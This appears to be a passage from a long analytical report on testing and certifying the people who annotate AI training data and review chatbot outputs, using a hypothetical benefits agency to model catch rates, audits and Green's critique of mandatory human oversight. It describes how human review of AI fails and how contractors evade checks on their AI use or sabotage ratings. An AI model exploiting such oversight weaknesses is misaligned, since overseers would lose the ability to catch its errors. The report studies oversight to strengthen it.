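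The standard covers people who annotate data for training generative AI. Some write example answers, while others rate or rank several answers to the same prompt, which is a form of output review. In one of the standard's examples, a user planning a trip asks for an introduction to Beijing. The good answer describes the city, and the bad one recommends going to Nanjing instead.

Annotators have to go through these steps:

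1. They take training in the annotation rules, the software, ways of checking quality and safety, data security, typical risks (with real cases) and obeying the law.
2. They sit an exam on five abilities: knowing the relevant laws, understanding the annotation rules, using the software, judging safety risks and managing data securely.
3. Those who pass receive permission to work, and the organisation keeps a record of the exam.
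4. They retrain and resit the exam at regular intervals, or when the annotation rules change significantly. The organisation suspends or cancels the permission of anyone who fails.

The fourth step, which is triggered by a change of rules, comes close to what the benefits agency needs. But if engineers replaced the chatbot without changing the annotation rules, nobody would have to be retested before the next regular exam.

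The standard also divides the work into four roles. Annotators produce the labels, and reviewers check them. Arbitrators settle disagreements, while supervisors sample everyone's work and watch for security problems. The same person may not annotate and review in the same task. A 2024 draft was stricter and barred anyone from holding more than one role in a task, according to a translation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (*Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025). The final wording seems to let an arbitrator rule on a dispute about their own label.

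For safety data, which teaches a model to answer risky prompts acceptably, at least one reviewer must approve each item. If more than 5 per cent of the safety items fail the check, the organisation has to discard the whole batch. This gives it a good reason to train annotators well, but it would also discard less work if its reviewers were weak, because they would miss more bad items. If a batch of 1,000 items contains 80 bad ones, reviewers who catch 90 per cent of them will find 72, and the organisation will discard the batch. Reviewers who catch 60 per cent will find only 48, and the batch will pass with 32 bad items still in it.

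The exam has a similar problem because the organisation that runs the annotation project, or its client, sets and marks it, and the standard doesn't specify a pass mark. An inspector checks that the exam covered the right topics and that every working annotator has a record of passing, but not how hard the questions were. As the table above defines these terms, China has written rules for an employer's qualification but hasn't created an independent certificate or a licence.

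The word "safety" also covers more than most readers outside China would expect. CSET says the draft used it to include censoring content that criticises Communist Party rule or makes China look bad. The final version takes its list of main safety risks from a companion standard, GB/T 45654-2025. An annotator who scores well at judging safety risks may therefore be good at recognising dangerous instructions, political criticism, or both. In a note in *Cybersecurity Technology – Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, CSET doubts how far anyone can enforce the companion standard's stricter measures while Chinese AI firms compete so fiercely.

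GB/T 45674 wouldn't cover the benefits agency's reviewers even if the agency were in China, because they check answers before claimants see them and don't label training data. The agency could still borrow the standard's rule that nobody reviews their own work and its requirement to cancel a reviewer's permission after a failed exam.

### How AI developers have tested applicants

AI developers had been testing annotators for years before the Chinese standard appeared. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI chose the people who rated answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Applicants flagged sensitive text and ranked several answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI compared their choices with its researchers'. Applicants also wrote replies to delicate prompts, and the researchers scored these replies from one to seven. Finally,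 applicants named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI looked for about 75 per cent agreement and an average writing score of six, but these were soft cut-offs and the final choice was subjective.

Agreement of 75 per cent may not show much skill, because an applicant who flagged nothing would have reached it if a quarter of the test items were sensitive. OpenAI also changed its instructions after people had passed. It told them to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Someone whose rankings matched the researchers' under the first instruction might not have matched them under the second.

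Meta tested applicants more formally for Llama 2, a family of language models it released in 2023. *Llama 2* (2023) describes four tests. The first was a 50-minute test of grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. In the second, applicants had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80 per cent of the answers to questions about sensitive topics and ranking, and score four out of five for two pieces of writing. In the third, which was closest to reviewing, applicants graded and ranked answers to 31 questions and passed if they agreed with the Meta team's preferences on more than 26. In the fourth, they wrote replies to at least six of 18 prompts.

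It isn't clear whether everyone who compared answers for Llama 2 took these tests. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers collect such data, suggests that the tests may have applied only to people who wrote example answers. The survey found no comparable information in Meta's later publications, so the 2023 tests are poor evidence of what Meta does now.

Recent research projects are often more open about their tests. *D2VBench* (2026), which tests how AI models handle everyday conflicts of values, used annotators with at least a master's degree who had scored 85 out of 100 on a closed-book theory test. They then labelled 50 samples and had to match the expert answers with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) above 0.75. After training, they labelled another 50 samples, with much the same pass mark. Annotators were also meant to have "no obvious value biases", which is difficult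 to test fairly when the subject is how to choose between values.

A kappa can't show whether an applicant who disagreed with the experts was careless or had a good reason. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), which evaluates Russian-language models, dealt with this by having a supervisor read the applicant's comments whenever a score differed from the reference answer. The benefits agency could do the same. An applicant who rejects an answer because "apply soon" isn't a date has understood the job, even if the agency's specialists decided to accept that wording.

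Some projects keep checking reviewers' work after they start. *PLLuM* (2025) reports that the developers of a set of Polish language models admitted only annotators whose agreement with expert labels met a threshold, and continued to monitor quality. *Scalable multilingual PII annotation for responsible AI in LLMs* (2025) describes a project to label personal information in which applicants took an entry test and quality staff then scored their live work. Managers used the scores to decide whom to retrain, whom to remove and whom to give more work.

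Later checks can find unreliable reviewers whom an entry test missed, but they need a reliable standard of comparison. *Auto-Features* (2026), a project that matched phrases in car adverts to a list of features, used a language model to redo all 5,440 records and compared the results with the work of each of 44 annotator accounts. The researchers had planned to flag an account only if it agreed poorly with both the model and other people, but too few people had labelled the same records, so the rule flagged nobody. They then removed two accounts based only on their poor agreement with the model. One of the two annotators had linked the word "Alarm" to a power socket and a leather steering wheel.

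The researchers read every affected record before removing the two accounts, and the steering wheel case suggests they were right to do so. Agreement between people and the model then rose slightly, but this isn't evidence of better labels, because the researchers had removed people for disagreeing with the model and replaced those people's labels with the model's. Agreement between people didn't change. If the benefits agency dismissed reviewers for disagreeing with a critique tool, it might lose the ones who catch the tool's mistakes.

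Employers also use degrees as a filter. According to a Wired report quoted on Slashdot, Google's "super raters" needed a master's degree or a PhD. A degree is quick to check but, like a job title, it is poor evidence of reviewing skill.

### What an entry test can't secure

An entry test measures what people can do when they are trying to get the job, so it can't show how they will work afterwards. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, published in September, Cox (2026) reported that contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for having AI do some of the work. One contractor said that in a group of thousands there were "tons that have been caught". Another shared what they said was a termination letter, and said they had "needed a little boost" and took no joy in the work.

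Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers. Mercor told Cox that it hires people for their expertise and judgement, prohibits language models in its contracts and immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. The two contractors may have had all the abilities Mercor was looking for, but they weren't using them.

A contractor who has worked for several AI companies admitted choosing answers at random, or sometimes picking the worst one to sabotage the training. Seeded items would probably expose someone who did this all the time, but someone who does it occasionally is harder to spot. Suppose a rater who chooses between two answers normally agrees with experts 85 per cent of the time. If they reverse their choice on one item in five, their agreement falls to 71 per cent, which could also be the score of an honest but mediocre rater.

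Seeded items may not catch reviewers who use AI, since a good chatbot may give the right verdict. AI help may even make a review more thorough, as CriticGPT did. But an employer who pays for independent human judgement and gets a chatbot's output instead has lost the check it wanted, and can't tell from the scores.

According to an internal document seen by Cox, the people who check contractors' work are told not to use AI detectors, which are described as unreliable, or any other AI. They have to look for signs such as repetitive words or suspiciously fast work, and judge the overall pattern. Relying on one clue would be risky. If 50 of 1,000 contractors used AI, and a checker as good as the stronger readers studied by Russell and colleagues looked at one piece of work from each contractor, the checker would catch about 47 of the 50 and wrongly accuse 38 others.

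Contractors can also learn to avoid signs of AI use. HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* summarises New Scientist's interviews with workers. One, called "Alice", said only careless people get caught, because anyone can tell a chatbot to avoid its usual patterns. Another, "Bob", used AI against the rules and was then promoted to a job catching others who did. His employer took screenshots at random moments, and some showed ChatGPT open in another tab.

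"Carol" began using AI to check her work against the guidelines because she was terrified of losing her income, and she came to rely on it. Alice thought companies that want quality data should offer quality contracts. A few anonymous accounts can't show how common the practice is or that better pay would stop it, but they suggest that employers should ask why people cheat as well as how to catch them. For example, a benefits reviewer who pastes answers into a chatbot because she has 15 seconds for each one may stop if she has five minutes.

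Entry tests taken at home have the same problem, because the employer may be grading a chatbot's answers. ISO/IEC defines invigilation as supervising candidates to prevent cheating and leaks of exam material, and allows it to be done in person, remotely or by AI. Invigilation protects the exam but doesn't cover the 1,000 answers the reviewer reads afterwards.

### What airports do

Airport screeners, who look for weapons in X-ray images of bags, must pass a certification exam before they start work and recertify at intervals. Between exams, software projects pictures of guns, knives or bombs into the X-ray images of real bags. A screener who reports one learns that it was a test. If the screener lets the bag through, the software records a miss.

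The benefits agency could copy much of this, since its reviewers also look for rare faults among many sound items. It could tell them immediately whether they had caught a seeded fault, as airports do, and bar anyone who failed a recertification exam from approving answers until they had retrained.

The content of the test is harder to copy. Screeners at different airports look for much the same weapons, so airports can share a library of test images and its cost. But public chatbots answer different questions under different rules. A reviewer who can spot a wrong savings limit in an answer about British benefits may know nothing about Irish benefits. Rules also change, so a test written in January may be out of date in April.

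A test image also adds something that shouldn't be there, such as a gun, much like inserting a wrong figure into an answer. Everyone agrees that a gun should be flagged. But the agency's worst faults may be omissions, and specialists might reasonably disagree about whether an answer needed a missing sentence.

Finally, airport screeners can settle most doubts by opening the bag, which shows whether the suspicion was right and delays the passenger by a few minutes. A benefits reviewer who doubts an answer may have to wait a day for a specialist, and the claimant has to wait too. Airport screening is therefore a better model for checking figures against an official page than for judging whether an answer is complete or kind.

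### Certificates in AI skills and governance

Certificates with "AI" in the title may not test reviewing at all. SUCA's *Evaluation specification for generated artificial intelligence vocational skills* (2025), from an industry alliance in Shenzhen, sets out a certificate for people in product, programming, design and administrative jobs. It tests how well they use generative AI for tasks such as writing marketing copy or taking minutes.

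Candidates need 60 points out of 100 to pass. At beginner level, the knowledge exam counts for 65 per cent of the total, the practical exam for 20 and an assessment of how they deal with realistic problems for 15. There is no minimum mark for any part, so a candidate with full marks for knowledge could score zero on the other two and still pass with 65. The certificate is for AI users and is not meant to test reviewers, but an employer who saw it on a CV might easily misunderstand what it showed.

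AI governance certificates have a different purpose. The International Association of Privacy Professionals, for example, offers one with a multiple-choice exam on AI laws, risks and ways of managing a system's development and use. A candidate can pass without ever deciding whether a chatbot's answer should be sent. The certificate might suit a manager who writes an agency's review rules.

California's AB 1405 concerns the registration of AI auditors, who assess systems and the organisations that run them. It doesn't cover the people who review individual outputs. An auditor might examine whether the benefits agency tests its reviewers, but the auditor's registration wouldn't show whether any of those reviewers could catch a wrong savings limit.

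### The case for accreditation

The IAF's *Accredited Certification for Persons and Benefits Explained* promotes accredited certification as good for employers, regulators and the public as well as for the people certified. The IAF, or International Accreditation Forum, is an association of accreditation bodies, so it has an interest in the matter. Applied to AI reviewers, the argument would run roughly as follows:

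1. Some reviewers are much better than others, and the weaker ones let through errors that harm people.
2. The people harmed can't judge a reviewer's skill for themselves.
3. Employers can't always be trusted to judge it for them.
4. A standard exam can measure enough of the skill to be worth using.
5. An independent certifier would run the exam more honestly than an employer would.
6. Somebody has to check the certifiers, because candidates who pay for an exam may prefer an easy one.
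7. So reviewers whose mistakes can do serious harm should need a certificate from an accredited certifier.

Studies of related tasks, such as recognising AI-written articles and reading X-rays, give the first premise good support, though none of them involved checking benefits advice. The second premise is hard to dispute, since people who use a chatbot never meet its reviewers and may not know they exist.

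Premise 3 is plausible but has little direct evidence. An employer knows the job better than any outsider and pays for many of the mistakes. But an employer can also save money by setting an easy test, and the Chinese standard lets the same organisation train people, examine them and put them to work.

The argument depends most on premise 4. An exam could test whether people open a source and notice that it contradicts the answer, but it can't cover every employer's rules or how every chatbot behaves. A general exam may therefore not predict performance in a particular job. Researchers could test this by giving the same exam to reviewers at ten agencies, then comparing their marks with their catch rates and false rejection rates on seeded items at work. If people with high marks did no better than people with low ones, a certificate wouldn't identify better reviewers, however carefully its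 issuer ran the exam.

An independent certifier has no queue of AI outputs to clear, but it may still feel pressure to please its customers. The ISO/IEC standard for bodies that certify people has clauses on impartiality and on the certifier's connection with education or training, because a body that sells a course has a reason to pass its own students. Accreditation bodies use the standard to decide whether a certifier is fit to certify.

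Even if all six premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. A regulator could deal with dishonest employers by inspecting their tests, without making every reviewer sit an outside exam. An inspector could check whether the items were realistic and whether specialists agreed on the verdicts, and could have a sample of reviewers retake the test under supervision. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that certifying reviewers works better than inspecting employers. This is most likely to be true where many employers use reviewers for nearly the same job, staff often move between them, and each employer is too small to write a good test. Fifty small charities giving the same benefits advice might meet these conditions, but a national agency with its own specialists probably wouldn't.

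### Four objections

Reviewing skill can be specific to the task, so a general certificate in "AI output review" could overstate what its holder can do. One of the readers studied by Russell and colleagues, for example, was excellent at spotting ChatGPT's prose but much worse with Claude's. Certificates can be narrower, since ISO/IEC defines the scope of a certificate as the specific jobs, roles or functions that the person can perform competently. A certificate could therefore cover only factual answers about housing benefit. But narrow certificates cost more, because each needs its own exam and has fewer candidates to pay for it. It would be cheaper for the certifier to test habits that many jobs share, such as opening sources and recognising when to escalate, and for each employer to add a test on its own rules.

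Certificates may also go out of date when models change. A reader with a three-year certificate would remain certified even if they began to miss most AI-written articles when a newer model appeared. Certifiers could shorten that period or require a brief extra exam after a major release, but they would always be somewhat behind, because they have to find the new model's typical mistakes before writing questions about them. The employer sees those mistakes first, so it should decide who may review the new version and treat an older certificate as evidence only of skills that don't depend on the model.

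Certification could also shut out capable people. If an exam cost £300, someone earning £13 an hour would have to work about 23 hours to pay for it. Free tests can narrow the pool too. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) compared people and language models at marking passages of text. Of the 230 people who took its qualification task, 50 went on to the main one. The researchers had already limited the qualification task to native English speakers with an approval rate above 99 per cent on earlier jobs. They paid everyone for the qualification task, whatever the result, at an average of £9.58 an hour.

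Paying candidates and dropping unnecessary degree requirements would help with the cost, but a test could still exclude people for their opinions. An employer that admits only people who agree with its own researchers may lose those who see harms the researchers overlook. This doesn't matter for factual questions, such as what a savings limit is. But when reviewers judge whether an answer is insulting or frightening, an agency would do better to recruit people from different backgrounds and check that they work carefully, without requiring them to agree with an expert.

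The most serious concern is that employers could use certificates to avoid blame. If the agency gives its reviewers 15 seconds per answer and a claimant loses money because they miss an error, the agency could reply that every reviewer held an accredited certificate, and try to blame the reviewer or the certifier. Supporters of certification can fairly say that employers already do something similar when they call their reviewers "trained staff", and that a certificate at least involves an exam that outsiders can inspect.

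Lawmakers could reduce the danger by treating a certificate only as evidence about the reviewer. The agency would still have to show how much time the reviewer had, which sources were on the screen, whether the reject button worked and how many seeded faults its reviewers had caught that month. If it couldn't, the certificate should, if anything, count against the agency, because it would show that the agency had capable reviewers and gave them no real chance to do the job.

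## How uneven skill affects human review as a safeguard

Reviewers with the same certificate still differ in skill, so a claimant's protection depends partly on who reads the answer. Suppose the benefits agency has three reviewers, who catch 95, 80 and 50 per cent of faulty answers. Gaps this wide are realistic, judging by the studies of people reading X-rays and spotting AI-written articles.

### Three reviewers and one queue

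If the three reviewers split the queue of 1,000 answers equally and at random, each will see six or seven of the 20 faulty ones on average. The strongest will miss an average of 0.3, the middle one 1.3 and the weakest 3.3, so about five faulty answers will reach the public. Raising the weakest reviewer's catch rate to 80 per cent would cut this to three, while making the strongest perfect would cut it only to 4.7. The agency should therefore usually spend its training budget on the weakest reviewer, if that person can improve.

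When answers go to reviewers at random, the expected number of misses depends only on the team's average catch rate, which here is 75 per cent. Three people who each caught 75 per cent would also miss five. But an agency that knows its reviewers' strengths can catch more errors with the uneven team.

Suppose three reviewers catch 95, 80 and 50 per cent of faults, and two of them review each answer. Either can reject it, so a fault gets out only if both miss it. If their misses are independent, the chance of that is 1 per cent for the strongest and middle reviewers (0.05 × 0.20), 2.5 per cent for the strongest and weakest, and 10 per cent for the middle and weakest. The average across the three pairs is 4.5 per cent, so about 0.9 of every 20 faults would get out. If all three reviewers caught 75 per cent, 1.25 would get out. The uneven team does better because its weakest member always has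 a stronger partner.

It is optimistic to assume that reviewers make mistakes independently, because they all tend to get hard answers wrong. If the stronger reviewer in each pair catches everything the weaker one does, the weaker one adds nothing and two faults get through. With real pairs, the number of missed faults should be between 0.9 and two, as long as neither reviewer copies the other or takes less care because a colleague is also checking.

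### What each remedy costs

Adding a second reviewer for every answer means 1,000 more reviews, and more wrongful rejections if either reviewer can reject an answer. A reviewer who wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the 980 sound answers withholds 98 of them. Two such reviewers withhold 186 if their mistakes are independent. The agency could withhold an answer only when both reject it, which would cut wrongful rejections to about ten. But about nine faulty answers would then be released, more than with a single reviewer.

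Adjudication, in which a specialist decides when two reviewers disagree, avoids most of this trade-off. The Chinese standard for annotators has a separate role for this. In the benefits queue, the pairs would disagree on roughly 176 sound answers and eight faulty ones. If the specialist catches 95 per cent of faults and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of sound answers, the process would release about 1.3 faulty answers and withhold about 19 sound ones in total. These figures assume that the specialist does as well on disputed answers as on ordinary ones, which is doubtful because disputed answers are probably harder.

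Assigning questions by reviewer skill needs no extra reviews. In the earlier example, 100 hard questions accounted for 11 of the 20 faults. If the agency sends all 100 to its strongest reviewer and divides the rest so that everyone still reads a third of the queue, reviewers miss only three faults. However, the agency has to recognise hard questions in advance, and the strongest reviewer's catch rate may fall when reviewing so many hard questions.

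In a sampling audit, a specialist rereads some of the answers that reviewers approved. A random tenth of approvals would contain half a missed fault on average, and about 59 per cent of such samples would contain none. Random audits can therefore measure quality over many weeks, but they remove few faults from any one queue. A targeted audit removes more. If a specialist rereads all of the roughly 297 answers that the weakest reviewer approved, the number of faults that get through falls from five to about 1.8. That is one extra fault caught for every 94 extra reviews, compared with one for every 244 when a second reviewer reads everything.

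The agency can also choose which answers people review. In the earlier example, the critique tool flagged 18 of the 20 faulty answers and 98 sound ones. If the strongest reviewer reads only those 116 answers, they should miss about 0.9 faulty answers on average, and the two faulty answers the tool didn't flag will go out unreviewed.

| Arrangement | Reviews | Faulty answers let out | Sound answers wrongly rejected |
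|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer per answer, at random | 1,000 | 5.0 | 98 |
| The same, with the weakest reviewer raised to 80% | 1,000 | 3.0 | 98 |
| Hard questions go to the strongest reviewer | 1,000 | 3.0 | 98 |
| A specialist rereads the weakest reviewer's approvals | 1,297 | 1.8 | 113 |
| Two reviewers, either can reject | 2,000 | 0.9 | 186 |
| Two reviewers, and a specialist settles disagreements | 2,185 | 1.3 | 19 |
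| The strongest reviewer reads only flagged answers | 116 | 2.9 | 10 |

The apparent advantage in the last row depends almost entirely on the tool. If the tool flagged only half of the faulty answers, more than ten would get through, however good the reviewer was. An agency that filters its queue this way should still have someone read a random sample of the unflagged answers.

Several of these remedies require the agency to know who its strongest and weakest reviewers are, which is much easier than measuring each person's catch rate precisely. If the agency gives each reviewer work containing 20 seeded faults, the strongest should catch about 19 and the weakest about 10, and chance will rarely reverse the order.

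### Including the reviewer in the test

Tests of AI systems usually measure only the AI. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose a method that includes the reviewer. They work mostly at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. In their case study, an AI agent finishes a task and states its confidence, and the work goes to a person if that confidence is below a chosen level. The share of cases that end up right is then:

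R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Here c is the share of cases accepted without review, a is the AI's success rate on those cases, and h is the share of reviewed cases that the reviewer resolves correctly. Unlike a catch rate, h also falls when the reviewer spoils sound work.

The researchers applied the method to 16 AI systems and 750 clinical audits. One audit checks whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. They used half of the cases to choose the confidence level and the other half to test it. Working alone, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 had almost the same accuracy in the first half, at 72.8 and 72.5 per cent. But to meet a target of 76 per cent, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2 per cent of the test cases to a person and Sonnet 5 only 29.6 per cent, because Sonnet 5's confidence better predicted its mistakes.

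Reviewers' accuracy greatly affected how many cases they had to review. Chatrath and colleagues first assumed that reviewers resolve 90 per cent of cases correctly. When they lowered this to 80 per cent, the average share of cases needing review rose from 53.0 to 76.3 per cent across all systems and targets. Each review corrected fewer errors, so the system needed more reviews to reach the same target. In 311 of 496 combinations of system and target, every case went to a person.

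Better reviewers are not enough for every system, though. The model GLM-5.2 was so confident that it sent only 10.9 per cent of cases for review. Even perfect reviewers would have seen too little of its work to give enough statistical confidence that it met the target.

The researchers also calculated the minimum share of such cases (h) that reviewers would have to resolve for each system's arrangement to meet the target. It was about 68 per cent for Sonnet 5 and 81 per cent for GPT-5.4. If three reviewers resolved 95, 80 and 50 per cent, their average of 75 per cent would be high enough for Sonnet 5's arrangement but not for GPT-5.4's. An employer could test its staff against a figure like this before deploying a system.

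Nobody reviewed any cases in the case study, so the 90 per cent success rate for reviewers was an assumption. It may be too high, because people receive the cases about which the AI was least confident, and these may be harder for people too. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers' success may depend on which cases they receive, and want future evaluations to measure it directly.

A rule for choosing which outputs people review can also behave unpredictably. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o, by then an old model, sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. Yorke tried eight reasonable set-ups, such as with and without worked examples in the prompt, and applied the same rule to each, which was to refer any output scoring below 0.99 to a person. The rule flagged 0.9 per cent of outputs under one set-up and 41.0 per cent under another, although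 the set-ups' accuracy differed by only about two percentage points. In the benefits queue, people would review nine answers under the first set-up and 410 under the second.

How Yorke extracted the scores may partly explain this. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, the score could come from a word before the final answer. An agency that changed its prompt without checking the scores could get the same unexpected result, and its reviewers might suddenly have almost nothing to do or far too much.

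Sending people only the outputs on which several set-ups disagree would have a different weakness. Nobody would have reviewed the about 908 questions to which all eight set-ups gave the same label, although 191 of those labels differed from the one that human coders had chosen.

### Similar people, different treatment

Suppose the chatbot drafts the same wrong answer for two claimants. If the strongest reviewer checks one and the weakest checks the other, the first claimant has a 5 per cent chance of receiving bad advice and the second has a 50 per cent chance. If the agency assigns each answer to a reviewer at random, there is a 37.5 per cent chance that only one of the two claimants receives the bad advice.

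Random assignment at least spreads the risk of a missed error across claimants. If the weakest reviewer is the only one who reads Polish, every claimant who writes in Polish faces the higher risk, and the team's average catch rate of 75 per cent doesn't show this. The agency should therefore calculate catch rates separately for each language and for any group whose questions tend to go to the same person.

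Reviewers' preferences can also lead to unequal treatment. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites studies of American judges who saw a score predicting how likely a defendant was to reoffend or miss court. The judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a large experiment on whether professionals would correct a discriminatory AI, described by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do sums for five minutes and play a game in which they chose how much of a loan to repay. They then trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used each person's age, education,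 income, interview score, gender and nationality, while the "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

Next, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each looked at 12 pairs of these people and chose whom to hire or lend to. One group of 460 chose without AI, 474 saw a fair model's grades and 477 saw a generic model's. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

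In a conference abstract, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report that participants followed the AI's advice in 55 per cent of cases, whether or not the AI was biased. That is only slightly above chance, but the advice still changed whom participants chose. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, they still favoured Germans but no longer favoured women. With the generic AI, which favoured men and Germans, they discriminated against women and Italians.

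The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first claim well, because professionals who were warned and completely free to disagree still passed on some of the AI's bias. It is weaker evidence for the second, because the researchers compared people who had AI advice with people who had none, not with an AI deciding alone. Since participants ignored the generic AI's advice nearly half the time, they probably discriminated less against women than that AI would have alone.

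The participants also had little reason to prevent discrimination. They earned more if the person they chose performed well, and following either AI would have earned most of them more than their own choices did. Overseers whose job was to stop discrimination might have behaved differently. In Gaudeul and colleagues' follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. An agency can supply that guidance and check whether reviewers override the AI more often for some groups than for others.

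### How annotators' mistakes reach the model

Annotators' ratings can carry mistakes into the chatbot itself. In a common training method, developers build a "reward model" that learns to predict which of two answers annotators will prefer, then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly. The difference between two answers' scores comes from how annotators divided:

score difference = ln(share who preferred the first ÷ share who preferred the second)

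If 95 per cent of ratings favour the better answer, it leads by 2.9. Suppose instead that three annotators split the work equally and pick the better answer 95, 80 and 50 per cent of the time, the last no better than guessing. Together they favour the better answer in 75 per cent of their ratings, and its lead shrinks to 1.1. The chatbot still learns to favour the better answer, but more weakly, and the developer can partly compensate by collecting more ratings.

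More ratings don't help when annotators share a mistake, because they only reinforce the wrong preference in the reward model. Suppose one of three annotators knows that a heating grant has a closing date, and the other two don't, so they prefer a shorter answer that omits it. The complete answer gets a third of the votes and the reward model scores it 0.7 lower, so the chatbot learns to leave the date out. Reviewers would then see this omission more often, and if they had the same training as the annotators, they would probably miss it too.

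Annotators can also share a mistake because they saw the same AI suggestion, as happened with crowdworkers who labelled group discussions with suggestions from GPT-4. A model trained on their labels would learn GPT-4's view of the discussions from data presented as human judgement. Sabotage, which one contractor admitted to, does more damage than guessing because each deliberately wrong choice cancels out someone else's right one. How much these errors affect a finished chatbot depends on how the developer filters and combines the ratings.

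### Green's case against mandatory oversight

If review is this uneven, a law that requires it may do less than lawmakers expect. Green argues that such laws can even do harm. He examined 41 policy documents, including 23 laws or bills, and found that governments often allow algorithms in serious decisions as long as a person oversees them.

He argues that this condition protects people only if overseers can spot and correct the algorithm's mistakes, and that most research suggests they can't do so reliably. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges readily overrode their algorithms, but often to detain people whom the algorithm had recommended releasing. Explaining how an algorithm reached its recommendation can make people trust it more even when it is wrong.

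If that is right, requiring human oversight leaves much of the harm in place. It also reassures officials and the public, so agencies adopt systems they would otherwise have had to improve or abandon. When something goes wrong, managers can blame the employee who approved the decision. Green concludes that mandatory oversight gives flawed systems undeserved legitimacy.

Green illustrates this with *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. He thinks the court was right to worry about errors and bias in the score but wrong to expect judges' discretion to fix them.

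The same thing could happen at the benefits agency without anyone intending it. Suppose a manager replaces the chatbot with a cheaper one that gets 8 per cent of answers wrong instead of 2 per cent, on the grounds that a person checks everything. The three reviewers catch 75 per cent of faulty answers on average, so they would let through 20 of the 80 in every 1,000 answers. That is as many as the old chatbot would have let through with no reviewers.

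The argument depends most on the claim that people can't oversee algorithms reliably, which is stronger for some tasks than for others. Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions that a judge can't look up, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, whereas a benefits reviewer can usually look up the answer. Green himself mentions a counterexample, an evaluation of a child-welfare algorithm in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of its errors. Unreliable review can still be worth having. A team that catches 15 of 20 faults has done some good, and the harm comes from telling the public that it catches them all.

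The claim about reassurance is harder to test, because nobody can observe what an agency would have done if the law had not offered human oversight as a solution. *Loomis* fits the claim, but the court might have allowed the score anyway.

Green would still let governments use algorithms with human oversight, but under his proposal an agency must first justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and then get public approval. This would move the burden of proof from the person harmed to the agency.

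### Who gets the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) describes a "moral crumple zone" as an employee who takes the blame for an accident involving a system they barely control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the employee absorbs the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogging that started the accident,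 and had kept the reactor running.

Uneven skill makes it easier to blame one person. At the benefits agency, the weakest reviewer accounts for two-thirds of the missed faults, so an investigation that counted mistakes would quickly single them out. But the agency gave this person a third of the queue, perhaps without ever testing them. If it dismissed them and hired a replacement at random from the same applicants, it might soon have the same problem.

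It can still be fair to blame a reviewer who had the time, the source and the authority to reject an answer but approved it unread, because that reviewer had control. An investigator could give the same answer to several other competent reviewers under the same conditions. If most of them also approve it, the conditions or the training are more likely to be the cause, but if nearly all of them reject it, the agency has better grounds for holding the individual responsible.

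### When review demonstrably helps

Walter (2023) concludes from evidence like Green's that organisations should use human monitors only in cases where they have shown that the monitors prevent harm. Experience alone may not be enough to make people effective monitors. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how it worked.

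For the benefits agency, a convincing demonstration would have to meet several conditions:

- Reviewers can check each answer against something other than the AI, such as the official page.
- The agency measures every reviewer's catch rate and false rejection rate with seeded items, on the real screen and at the normal pace.
- The benefit outweighs the cost. Compared with sending everything out unread, one reviewer per answer stops 15 faulty answers and withholds 98 sound ones. That is worthwhile only if a faulty answer does more than about 6.5 times as much harm as a missing one, before counting wages.
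- Reviewers can stop an answer and don't suffer for doing so.
- The agency decides in advance how many missed faults would lead it to suspend the chatbot.

The last condition is the best reply to Green, because if a poor result can shut the chatbot down, having reviewers no longer guarantees that it stays in use.

An organisation can sincerely promise human review without giving reviewers what they need to do it well. A legal commentary on Mondaq distinguishes three things that organisations call a "control". A stated control is what a policy says should happen, such as a person reviewing every answer. An operating control is the arrangement that makes it happen, including the reviewer's training, time, information and power to reject answers. Evidence of operation is the record showing that the arrangement worked in a given case or period.

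An agency can have a stated control that doesn't operate in practice. The commentary's example is a reviewer who can technically reject an output but has several hundred to clear by the end of the day. An agency can also keep detailed records of a process that doesn't work. Yorke's experiment shows why the trigger for review also needs checking, since "people review low-confidence answers" could be true whether an agency sends them nine answers or 410.

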